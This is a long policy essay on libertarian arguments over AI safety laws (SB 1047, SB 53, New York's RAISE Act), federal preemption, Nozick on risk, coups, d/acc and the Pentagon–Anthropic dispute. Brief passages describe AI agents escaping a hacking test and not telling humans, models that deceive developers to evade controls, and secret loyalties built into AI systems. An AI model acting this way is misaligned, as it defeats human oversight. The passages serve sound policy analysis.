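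Libertarians usually like leaving decisions to the states because people can move away from a bad law. But a company in Austin could have avoided this one only by giving up its customers in California, which Wiener called the fifth largest economy in the world, and Texans have no vote in Sacramento. This objection is serious, but it undermines another one. The June signers also warned that the bill would drive companies out of California, and a company would gain little by moving to Texas if the law still applied to it there.

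Wiener replied that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress "has not passed major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks". He thought California had to act because Washington would not. The bill also yielded to any federal law that preempted it, so Congress could have taken over the subject at any time. Someone who shares Thierer's view would answer that Congress had deliberately left the internet and other new technology alone, with excellent results, and that one state should not be able to reverse that choice for the whole country. Redrafting the bill could not have settled this disagreement about whether the lack of a federal law was a gap to fill or a policy to keep.

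### The veto

The Senate passed the bill 29 to 9 in its final vote, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. By then, supporting it had become a test of loyalty. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on Lawfare's podcast that people who didn't support the bill could no longer expect a warm welcome in the AI safety community.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill chose models by their cost and size. He said smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large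 system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

The complaint about high-risk settings resembles R Street's preference for regulating how people use AI. But the complaint about small models would justify broader regulation, since the legislature could have met it only by regulating the small developers Wiener had deliberately exempted. Newsom's remark about basic functions is also misleading, because the bill required tests for catastrophic harm and set no standards for how chatbots summarise documents.

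Newsom rejected much of the rest of the libertarian case. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He wrote that, with Congress inactive, a "California-only approach may well be warranted".

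## Split libertarian verdicts on transparency laws

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. Scott Wiener wrote both. SB 53 requires companies to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and then do what they published. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require them to take reasonable care or hold back a dangerous model. Most free-market analysts who wrote about SB 1047 had opposed it, but they disagreed about SB 53.

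### What the two laws require

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect their models from theft. With each new model, they must publish summaries of its risk assessments. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

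A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists what Wiener gave up to satisfy opponents, including independent audits from 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million.

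New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes, then signed an amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets the same thresholds as California's law and requires nearly the same public disclosures.

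| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle the risk of such incidents | No provision |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
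| Who can add duties | The legislature | The regulator can add reporting duties by rule |

Under both laws, a developer has only 24 hours to warn the authorities if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

California's protection for whistleblowers is strong but narrow. An employee whose job includes managing these risks may report a danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. If the company then fires the employee, and the employee shows that the report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway. An engineer with other duties must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

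### Why some libertarians accepted disclosure

Dean Ball had attacked SB 1047 from its first week. About two weeks after the veto, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, who still disagreed with him about that bill, published a joint proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They pointed out that the most advanced research now happens inside a few companies that seldom publish it. An ignorant public might pass "clueless laws", they thought, or do nothing when something needed doing. They wanted companies to:

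- announce when a model in development first reaches a major new capability
- publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow
- publish their reasons for thinking their models won't cause a catastrophe
- let employees report dangers without retaliation

No official would have to approve anything. SB 53 adopted part of the third measure, and the fourth for some employees. It doesn't require companies to publish their training goals, and they report what they learn about unreleased models to the state in confidence.

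Ball spent part of 2025 as an AI adviser in the Trump White House. In September, after leaving, he called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. On 2 October, three days after Newsom signed the bill, Ball used Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* to propose a federal law that built on it. He thinks government rules on how to make models safe would probably cause more problems than they solved. People harmed by AI can already sue under the common law, so for now he would only require developers to tell the public what they are doing.

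Disclosure could help such lawsuits a good deal. Suppose a company publishes a promise to test every model for hacking ability, skips the test on one, and that model breaks into a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyer can cite the promise as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Customers and insurers can also read it before anything goes wrong.

Ball's bill was also stricter than California's in one respect, because it would have covered companies based on their research spending rather than their revenue. His example was Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily and intends to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence. If the company has little revenue, SB 53 requires it to publish only a short report when it releases a model, so the public might learn nothing until the superintelligence is on sale.

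The Reason Foundation, which publishes Reason magazine, was also fairly pleased with SB 53. Its piece *California's AI law works by staying narrow* called the law "already a better first step" than SB 1047, because lawmakers would learn from real incidents before they wrote stricter rules. The foundation worried that the quarterly summaries, which companies must file even when nothing has changed, could turn into "bureaucratic sludge".

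SB 53 doesn't fit this reasoning as well as its libertarian supporters suggest. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, so a customer or insurer can't learn from them which company had an accident. The law also penalises a company for breaking its own framework but lets the company choose most of what it promises there. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, since a promise only to "consider appropriate testing" is hard to break.

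### Why others rejected it

Collin McCune of Andreessen's firm warned that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players", according to Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025). It is hard to see how the law would do this directly. A start-up is unlikely to train a model large enough to be covered, and one that did would have to report critical incidents and publish some basic facts, such as the languages the model supports. The penalty clause names only large developers. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) makes a better version of the complaint, which is that rules for the biggest models also affect the start-ups that build on them. But SB 53 cost the big developers little, so they would have few costs to pass on to those start-ups.

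Adam Thierer objected mainly to states regulating AI at all. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* quotes him telling the House of Representatives in September 2025 that AI companies faced "the prospect of many state governments importing European-style" regulation. He was talking about state regulation in general, and state legislators had by then introduced about 1,000 AI bills. His description doesn't fit SB 53 well, because that law doesn't let any official keep a model off the market.

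Opponents often call the result a patchwork. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market group, asked in March for a federal framework that "supplants the growing patchwork of state laws". The frontier laws fit that description least well. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that RAISE "harmonizes directly with existing rules", and Illinois has since passed a third law on the same model.

The charge is much more convincing when applied to other AI laws. In Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (January 2026), Ball complained that legislators were calling many kinds of bills "transparency" because it sounded milder than regulation. One Missouri bill would require everyone who shares a picture "created or modified" with AI to label it, which he thought might cover photographs taken with a modern camera's autofocus. A New York bill would require health insurers to hand over the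 training data of any AI they used to decide claims, though an insurer using GPT-5.2 would be very unlikely to have OpenAI's data. Ball had not turned against SB 53, but he no longer thought that calling a law "transparency" indicated how burdensome it was.

Another libertarian objection is that disclosure laws compel speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, Elon Musk's social media company, against a California law that required such companies to report how they defined and policed hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law made them express opinions on controversial subjects. SB 53 mostly requires AI companies to report facts about their own tests, and lets them set their own thresholds for danger. But whether AI could cause a catastrophe is also controversial, and a developer who thinks the idea is silly must still publish a plan for it. The objection seems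 weaker against SB 53 than in X's case, though a court might disagree.

The best libertarian objection to RAISE is about registration. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The law gives the regulator no grounds for refusing a properly completed statement, so although the requirement resembles a licence, it is closer to registering a car than to getting a drug approved. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered. However, the regulator can add reporting duties without another vote of the legislature, and someone who could accept SB 53 might reasonably oppose RAISE for that reason alone.

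### Washington or the states

A libertarian who dislikes state AI laws can ask Congress to override them, but this means giving Washington more power in the hope of getting less regulation.

The first attempt was a moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that it would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July 2025, by 99 votes to 1 according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. That count exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that the pressure to centralise power over AI outlasted the provision. Republicans did soon try to add preemption to a defence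 bill, but failed.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* says the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and on cutting states' federal money for broadband. Hochul signed RAISE about a week later. In March the White House released a framework for a federal law. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the White House defended preemption by pointing to "woke" laws such as RAISE. RAISE, however, is about biological weapons and runaway software.

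The threat to broadband money seems to have stopped few states from passing AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that by July, 61% of the states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had done so that year. The states that had not had more broadband money at stake, an average of $921 million compared with $742 million for those that had, but that gap would reverse once California passed an AI law, as it was widely expected to.

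The disagreement also crosses party lines. Ball notes that Colorado's Democratic governor supported the 2025 moratorium, while Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, has backed an "AI Bill of Rights" for his state even though Trump wants the states to stay out of AI regulation.

Libertarians have good arguments both for and against letting states regulate AI. Suppose each of the fifty states has a 2% chance in a given year of passing a really bad law that affects AI companies everywhere. If the states act independently, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass such a law. Congress would need very poor judgment to pose a greater risk. But a company can withdraw from a small state, and other states can watch what happens there, whereas escaping a bad federal law means leaving the country. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* acknowledges that the Supreme Court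 has praised local differences as well as warning against "economic Balkanization".

Ball tries to respect both concerns in his proposal. For three years, states could not pass new laws on how AI developers set prices, avoid discrimination, disclose information or deal with mental health. They could still decide how their own schools and therapists used AI, and their courts could apply ordinary law to it. This division is sensible because each state can govern what happens within its borders without redesigning a product for the other forty-nine. It also means Ball accepts federal disclosure rules of the kind he would forbid states to add.

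Congress has been more interested in tougher bargains than in that one. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In return, the leading laboratories would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

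Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A libertarian who asked for preemption to escape SB 53 could therefore end up under a federal law stronger than SB 1047, and could not avoid it by moving to another state.

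By early December, Congress had passed none of these bills. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democrats' midterm victory won't end the patchwork but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### Whether the first step led to a second

Some opponents grant that disclosure requirements are mild but oppose them because they expect licensing to come next. They can quote Dario Amodei's essay "Policy on the AI Exponential", in which he wrote that measures such as transparency laws and export controls "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". He called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models would go through testing and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) dates the essay to 10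 June 2026, less than nine months after Newsom signed SB 53.

Amodei explains the change in terms a libertarian would recognise. He accepts Hayek's point that regulators often lack the knowledge to make good decisions. He says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so early rules would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. In his view, transparency would produce the evidence for more precise laws later. He thinks the risks became undeniable in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved dangerously good at hacking.

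He doesn't want more regulation of everything. In the same essay he worries that drug regulators, who typically spend seven or eight years on a new medicine, will be too slow for the discoveries AI makes possible. He wants them to accept computer simulations in place of some trials and animal tests, once the simulations work.

The critics correctly predicted what safety advocates would ask for, but this was easy because the advocates had said so. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* called disclosure "a practical first step" that could help show whether more regulation was warranted. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* criticized the law for having no systematic way to check whether companies obeyed it, and quoted Newsom's verdict that it "does a little, not enough".

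To justify opposing a mild law, though, critics need the stronger claim that passing it makes a strict one more likely. There is much less evidence for that. Amodei said he asked for the next law because of what new models could do. California's first report on safety incidents isn't due until January 2027, so it can't have influenced him, even though he had wanted evidence from transparency to shape that law. Wiener proposed the strict bill before the mild one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that followed existing industry practice became law.

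Critics can still point to provisions in the two laws that could lead to their expansion. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change who the law covers. Regulators rarely recommend reducing their own duties, and New York's must include any changes it recommends in an annual report from 2028.

A weak law might instead delay a strict one by letting companies say the matter is already being dealt with. The Reason Foundation, by contrast, fears that legislators will turn to "heavier tools" if the reports become a formality. Licensing would then follow because disclosure had failed, so libertarians would have an interest in making SB 53 work.

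### What the laws have achieved so far

Nobody can yet say much about the laws' results. RAISE has not taken effect, and California has published no figures on incidents. The large developers already had safety frameworks before SB 53, so their frameworks today are not evidence that the law works.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of SB 53's reporting rule. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require that someone died or was hurt, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack seems to fall well short of all three. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of hacking, not deception, and none of them told a human what they were doing. A lawyer could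 argue either way about whether keeping quiet is a deceptive technique.

So OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the year's most alarming AI incident, though it did disclose the attack. The gap is partly a concession to the bill's opponents, as the committee analysis records that Wiener had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". If California's January report counts no incidents for that year, the legislature will have good reason to widen the definition, and critics could then cite the change as another step toward heavier regulation.

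## Whether AI safety measures protect liberty or threaten it

The dispute over SB 53 was partly about how much a state may demand of a company that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Nearly all libertarians agree that the state may punish a person who injures others. But a laboratory that trains a risky model may never injure anyone, and the people who want to restrain it can point only to a probability of harm.

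The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick addressed this problem in a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His answer helps safety advocates more than one might expect, though it leaves out the number they most need.

### Nozick on acts that only might harm others

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* quotes Nozick's opening claim that individuals have rights and that "there are things no person or group may do to them". He pictures these rights as a boundary around each person and asks why a community should ever forbid someone to cross it, when it could let them cross and make them pay for the damage.

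One reason to forbid an act, rather than allow it with compensation, is that money can't make up for some injuries. Another is that the person responsible may not have enough money. Nozick is most interested in a third reason, fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and won $2,000 might think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger tells the same person that he may break their arm next month and will pay $2,000 if he does, the person will spend the month afraid. Nobody would compensate all the people who were frightened but not injured, so a community may forbid such acts outright.

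Nozick doesn't want to forbid every risk, because mines and trains endanger passers-by too. He lists three ways to treat a risky act:

- forbid it, and punish anyone who does it even if no harm results
- allow it, provided the person compensates anyone actually harmed
- allow it, provided the person compensates everyone exposed to the risk

He can't say how likely a harm must be before the first option is right. People who believe in natural rights usually hold that stealing even a penny violates them, so they can't dismiss a risk merely because the expected harm is small. But if every small risk violated somebody's rights, nobody could drive without violating them.

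He does say what a community owes the people it restrains. If it forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, it should pay for the taxis, because almost everyone else drives and that driver might never have hit anyone. It owes nothing to a person it stops from playing Russian roulette on others, or to a factory owner it bars from using a "very risky but efficient" process. The owner has lost the most profitable option but can still earn a living like everybody else.

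An AI company forbidden to train one dangerous model is in much the same position as the factory owner. It can still sell its older models, and hardly anyone else trains such systems, so by Nozick's rule the public would owe it no compensation. But if a ban extended from data centres to home computers, it would forbid something ordinary people do every day, and the public would have to compensate them.

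### One chance in a thousand

Suppose a firm's project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and is otherwise harmless. The firm would be exposing each of the world's 8.2 billion people to roughly eight times the risk an American runs of dying on the roads in a year.

The firm can't compensate the people it harms, because nobody would be left to pay. It could try to pay everyone in advance for bearing the risk. American regulators value a life saved at about $13 million, so a fair payment for a 1 in 1,000 risk of death is about $13,000 per person. The table applies that value to the whole world.

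| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Payment per person | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | $13,000 | $107 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | $13 | $107 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | About 1 cent | $107 million |

The first bill is close to the world's annual output, so the community has to forbid the project. If the probability is 1 in a billion, sending everybody a cent would cost far more than the cent itself, and a sensible community would let the firm go ahead, just as it lets trains run. Two libertarians can therefore accept every step of the reasoning and still disagree about whether to stop the firm, because they estimate the probability differently.

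They might disagree widely. In the survey that Alexander cites, over half of the researchers put the danger from AI as a whole at 10% or more, at least a hundred times the risk in the example, and 72% wanted society to prioritize safety research more. Andreessen seems to put the risk near zero.

Nozick hints at a way to handle the disagreement. In discussing people who punish wrongdoers on their own, he considers stopping someone whose method "isn't known not to be risky". For AI, this would require the company to show that its project is safe. If the same rule covered every activity, it would be the precautionary principle, which is hard to reconcile with his presumption in favour of liberty. A libertarian could limit this shift in the burden of proof to harms that would affect everyone and could not be compensated. That seems a reasonable compromise, though a company would find it very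 hard to prove that the chance of something unprecedented is below one in a million.

The firm could also reply that its AI would save more lives through medicine than the project put at risk. But full compensation, as Nozick defines it, must leave each person no worse off. A dying patient might accept the risk while a healthy twenty-year-old refused it, and a net saving of lives wouldn't compensate the twenty-year-old.

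Nozick's theory also causes trouble for regulators. If ten firms each impose a 1 in 10,000 risk, the total risk is again about 1 in 1,000. Nozick thinks people may join together to forbid a dangerous total, but he denies that any person or group is entitled to pick who may continue, which is what a licensing agency does. A uniform limit on every firm fits his view better, although somebody would still have to choose the limit.

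Nozick lets anyone act in self-defence, so a person convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe might claim a right to attack a laboratory. His answer is that people who enforce justice privately endanger everyone else. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he thought this danger justified banning private enforcement and compensating those the ban restrained. The community therefore needs a reliable public procedure for judging the risk, and should not leave that judgment to a frightened individual.

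Some libertarians reject the whole argument for a public authority. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's attempt fails at every step. An anarchist who agrees may still stop a game of Russian roulette, but would need some private way to settle disputes when nobody knows how many chambers the gun has.

### Fewer people to say no

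The danger to liberty discussed so far is death. Safety advocates also worry that people could survive but lose their freedom, and libertarians have many reasons of their own to share that worry.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. In *AI-enabled coups*, their report for the research group Forethought, they think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. Even dictators now depend on other people, they point out, because an army needs soldiers and a government needs civil servants, any of whom may refuse an order.

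Advanced AI could remove this protection in several ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to him alone. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots would pass their security tests but later obey someone else. A few insiders could keep the best systems for planning, persuasion and hacking to themselves until they were strong enough to act.

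The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. If it needs 1,000 officers, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. With ten officers, the chance is about 90%. Real conspirators aren't independent, and many past coups needed far fewer than 1,000 people, but replacing people with obedient machines would still make a plot easier to keep secret.

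The remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose should appeal to most libertarians. AI projects would audit their systems for secret loyalties and share those systems with several outside parties. Governments would adopt principles for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Their proposal for closer government oversight of frontier projects is more awkward, because they list heads of state among the likely plotters.

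### Losing influence by degrees

People can lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of American output and consumers buy about 70% of it, so firms have to please both. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does the work better, firms and governments that insist on human staff will lose to those that don't, even if every AI does what its owner asks.

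They compare the result to a "rentier state", which lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would gain little by educating people or letting them vote. It could also use AI to predict protests and break them up, so people would lose protest as a last resort. In the milder version of this future, people are rich but have little say in anything. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

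Norway is a counterexample, because it has had enormous oil revenue for decades and remains a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and the government still needs Norwegians to run the country. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption seems doubtful, because people who were losing their jobs would still have votes for some years and might interrupt the progress themselves.

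Libertarians would find this argument harder to use than the one about coups. Every step could be a voluntary trade that violates no one's rights. If a shopkeeper replaces her accountant with an AI, the accountant has no right to stop her. Preventing the final result might require taxes on AI, payments to people without work or rules that keep humans in certain jobs, all of which need a larger state than any disclosure law does. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it. A libertarian could easily take from them, at most, a case for keeping human judges, soldiers and police, since a constitution can legitimately limit the state's own choices.

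### What a catastrophe would do to liberty

Governments take power in emergencies and are slow to give it back. The economist Robert Higgs made this a standard libertarian argument with *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). The book describes how American government grew in wars and depressions and shrank only partly afterwards. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The government later used the act to justify collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, and did not stop until 2015.

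An AI disaster that killed a million people would surely lead legislators to pass harsher laws than SB 1047, and they would write them in a panic. A libertarian might therefore accept a mild law now if it makes those emergency laws less likely. Suppose the emergency laws would take away 100 times as much liberty as the mild law. The mild law is then worth having if it lowers the chance of the emergency laws by more than one percentage point. If they would take away only ten times as much, it has to lower the chance by more than ten points, which would be a large effect for a requirement to publish a safety plan.

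But one can defend almost any restriction this way by imagining a worse one. A government could also claim emergency powers in response to the warnings, before any disaster. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that if safety groups convinced Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government would have a strong motive to take the technology for itself. It also complains that supporters of a slowdown seldom explain why going slower would lead to wiser decisions.

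### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to reduce the danger without giving anyone much new power. Fortune (2023) described his essay "My techno-optimism" as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin called his position d/acc. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and Unchained quotes him as saying that the "d" could stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

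Buterin wants to speed up work on technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filters and quick tests that limit the spread of disease, secure software, and tools that help people check what they read. He argues that freedom tends to survive where defence is easy, because small communities can look after themselves. When attack is easier, frightened people look for a strong protector, who may never leave. He compares the world he wants to Switzerland and the one he fears to a feudal landscape of lords and castles.

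Buterin (2025) returned to the subject in January 2025 in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, where he explains what goes wrong if one drops any part of the idea. Spreading powerful technology without favouring defence leaves the world exposed to disaster. Central control in the name of defence makes the centre itself a danger, and he suggests that government-funded research may have started the COVID-19 pandemic. Defence without acceleration gives up the great benefits of growth and lets whoever cheats pull ahead.

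Safety advocates had told Buterin that the plan would be fine if there were fifty years to carry it out, but that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. He took the objection seriously and said which rules he would support if the timeline were that short.

His first choice is legal liability, mainly for people who use AI but also for firms that deploy or develop it. He even suggests holding computer owners liable if an AI hacks their machines and uses them to do catastrophic harm. That would give every hospital and power company a reason to improve its security, but it would also punish a victim of the attack, and a lawsuit might force a small hospital to close.

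If he were convinced the world needed something more "muscular", as Bitcoinist quotes him, he would want a global "soft pause". According to Windows Central, the aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could switch off a rival's chips while keeping their own running. Home computers would be exempt.

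This design removes favouritism, one of the worst features of most emergency powers, but any one of the three bodies could halt nearly all large-scale AI by withholding its signature. Unintentional delays would also be a problem. If each body signed on time in 99% of weeks, then in about four years out of five the chips would miss at least one week. The bodies would have to be far more reliable than that, or the chips would need a grace period.

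Buterin also makes an argument about armed forces that both sides tend to neglect. He thinks they are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules. A pause built into the hardware would be harder for them to evade than a law.

Buterin admits that liability and the soft pause would only buy time, since AI that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. After that, safety would depend on the defences people had built. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* doubts that people would keep choosing defensive technology for generations, because incentives often shape a culture more than its ideals do. However, markets and democracy have lasted for centuries, and firms can sell defensive products such as locks for profit, without believing in d/acc.

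### The case that safety rules concentrate power

In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (Reason, 22 September 2026), Matthew Petti argues that the safety movement is creating the danger it claims to prevent. He writes that would-be regulators, some of whom run AI companies, want to keep the technology in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". He says a ban on uncontrolled research would need tyrannical enforcement, and would leave the public ignorant of what AI can do and without the tools to defend themselves against it.

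Petti blames a set of beliefs that the philosopher Émile Torres calls TESCREAL, an acronym that covers extropianism and effective altruism, among others. He thinks the AI laboratories and the doomers share these beliefs, including an almost religious expectation that superintelligence will soon replace people. His main example is the world government in *AI 2027*, which a benevolent AI runs after Washington has put all the laboratories under presidential control. He finds this supposed utopia dystopian, as most libertarians would.

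He also doubts the premises behind the fear. AI might always be very good at some tasks and poor at others, its self-improvement might not set off an intelligence explosion, and greater intelligence might not be enough to overcome human will or the workings of an economy. If he is right, the risk in Nozick's revolver example is much lower, and the case for strong measures loses most of its support.

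His charge of secrecy fits some proposals but not others. The draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute would restrict what researchers may publish, and a single national project would probably classify nearly everything. But SB 53 makes companies publish information they could otherwise hide. A disclosure law would also be unlikely to create the monopoly he fears, though a rule that lets only a few approved firms train large models easily could.

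The writer and technologist Ramez Naam argues for spreading AI widely. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), he calls concentrated power the greatest risk and draws on his family's stories of life under an Egyptian dictatorship. He thinks the people who defend critical infrastructure need broad access to good models, because attackers will have them anyway.

Open models are the simplest way to provide that access. A company or government can cut off a journalist who rents a closed model, or quietly change the model's answers, but it can't do either if the journalist runs an open model on their own computer. Outsiders can also inspect an open model's internals for hidden loyalties, which would help with one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues describe.

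In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter against possible federal limits on open-weight models. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed within days of its publication, after their absence drew attention, but Anthropic did not. Masnick didn't believe Anthropic's claim that it opposed a ban. It matters to Petti's argument that the most safety-minded of the large laboratories was also the one that had never released an open model.

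One good reply to the case for open models is that a copy of a model isn't much use against an opponent with far more computers. A citizen running one copy has the same knowledge as a government running a million but far less power, so open models would protect people against censorship much better than against an army.

Wider access to AI models also gives attackers copies. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model will reach competitors and eventually open models. A small group could then disable important systems at a critical moment without overwhelming force. Wider access therefore makes it harder for the people at the top to monopolise power, and easier for people outside government to disrupt it. Which effect is larger depends on whether a model helps defenders more than attackers. That may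 be true of software, where a system's owner can find and fix the flaws first. It is much less likely for engineered diseases, because defenders have to produce a vaccine and distribute it to millions of people.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Much of this argument concerns the future, but in 2026 the US government and the AI company Anthropic fought over who controls a powerful model, Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was already using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

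In late February Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic a deadline to drop the restrictions. Amodei refused, arguing that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also said the law already let the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in illegal surveillance and that a private company shouldn't decide how the military operates.

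On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label officials had normally used for foreign firms. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they looked like punishment for criticising the government. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

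Under freedom of contract, Anthropic may refuse to sell its model for a purpose it dislikes, and the government may buy from another supplier. The government had a point about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. But trying to keep other companies from dealing with Anthropic goes well beyond switching suppliers, and few libertarians would defend it.

The dispute fits the libertarian prediction that officials will use any power they have over an AI company to make it obey. It also shows that they can do so without an AI safety law, so defeating SB 1047 did not protect Anthropic. The government relied on its position as a customer and its national security powers, and Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950.

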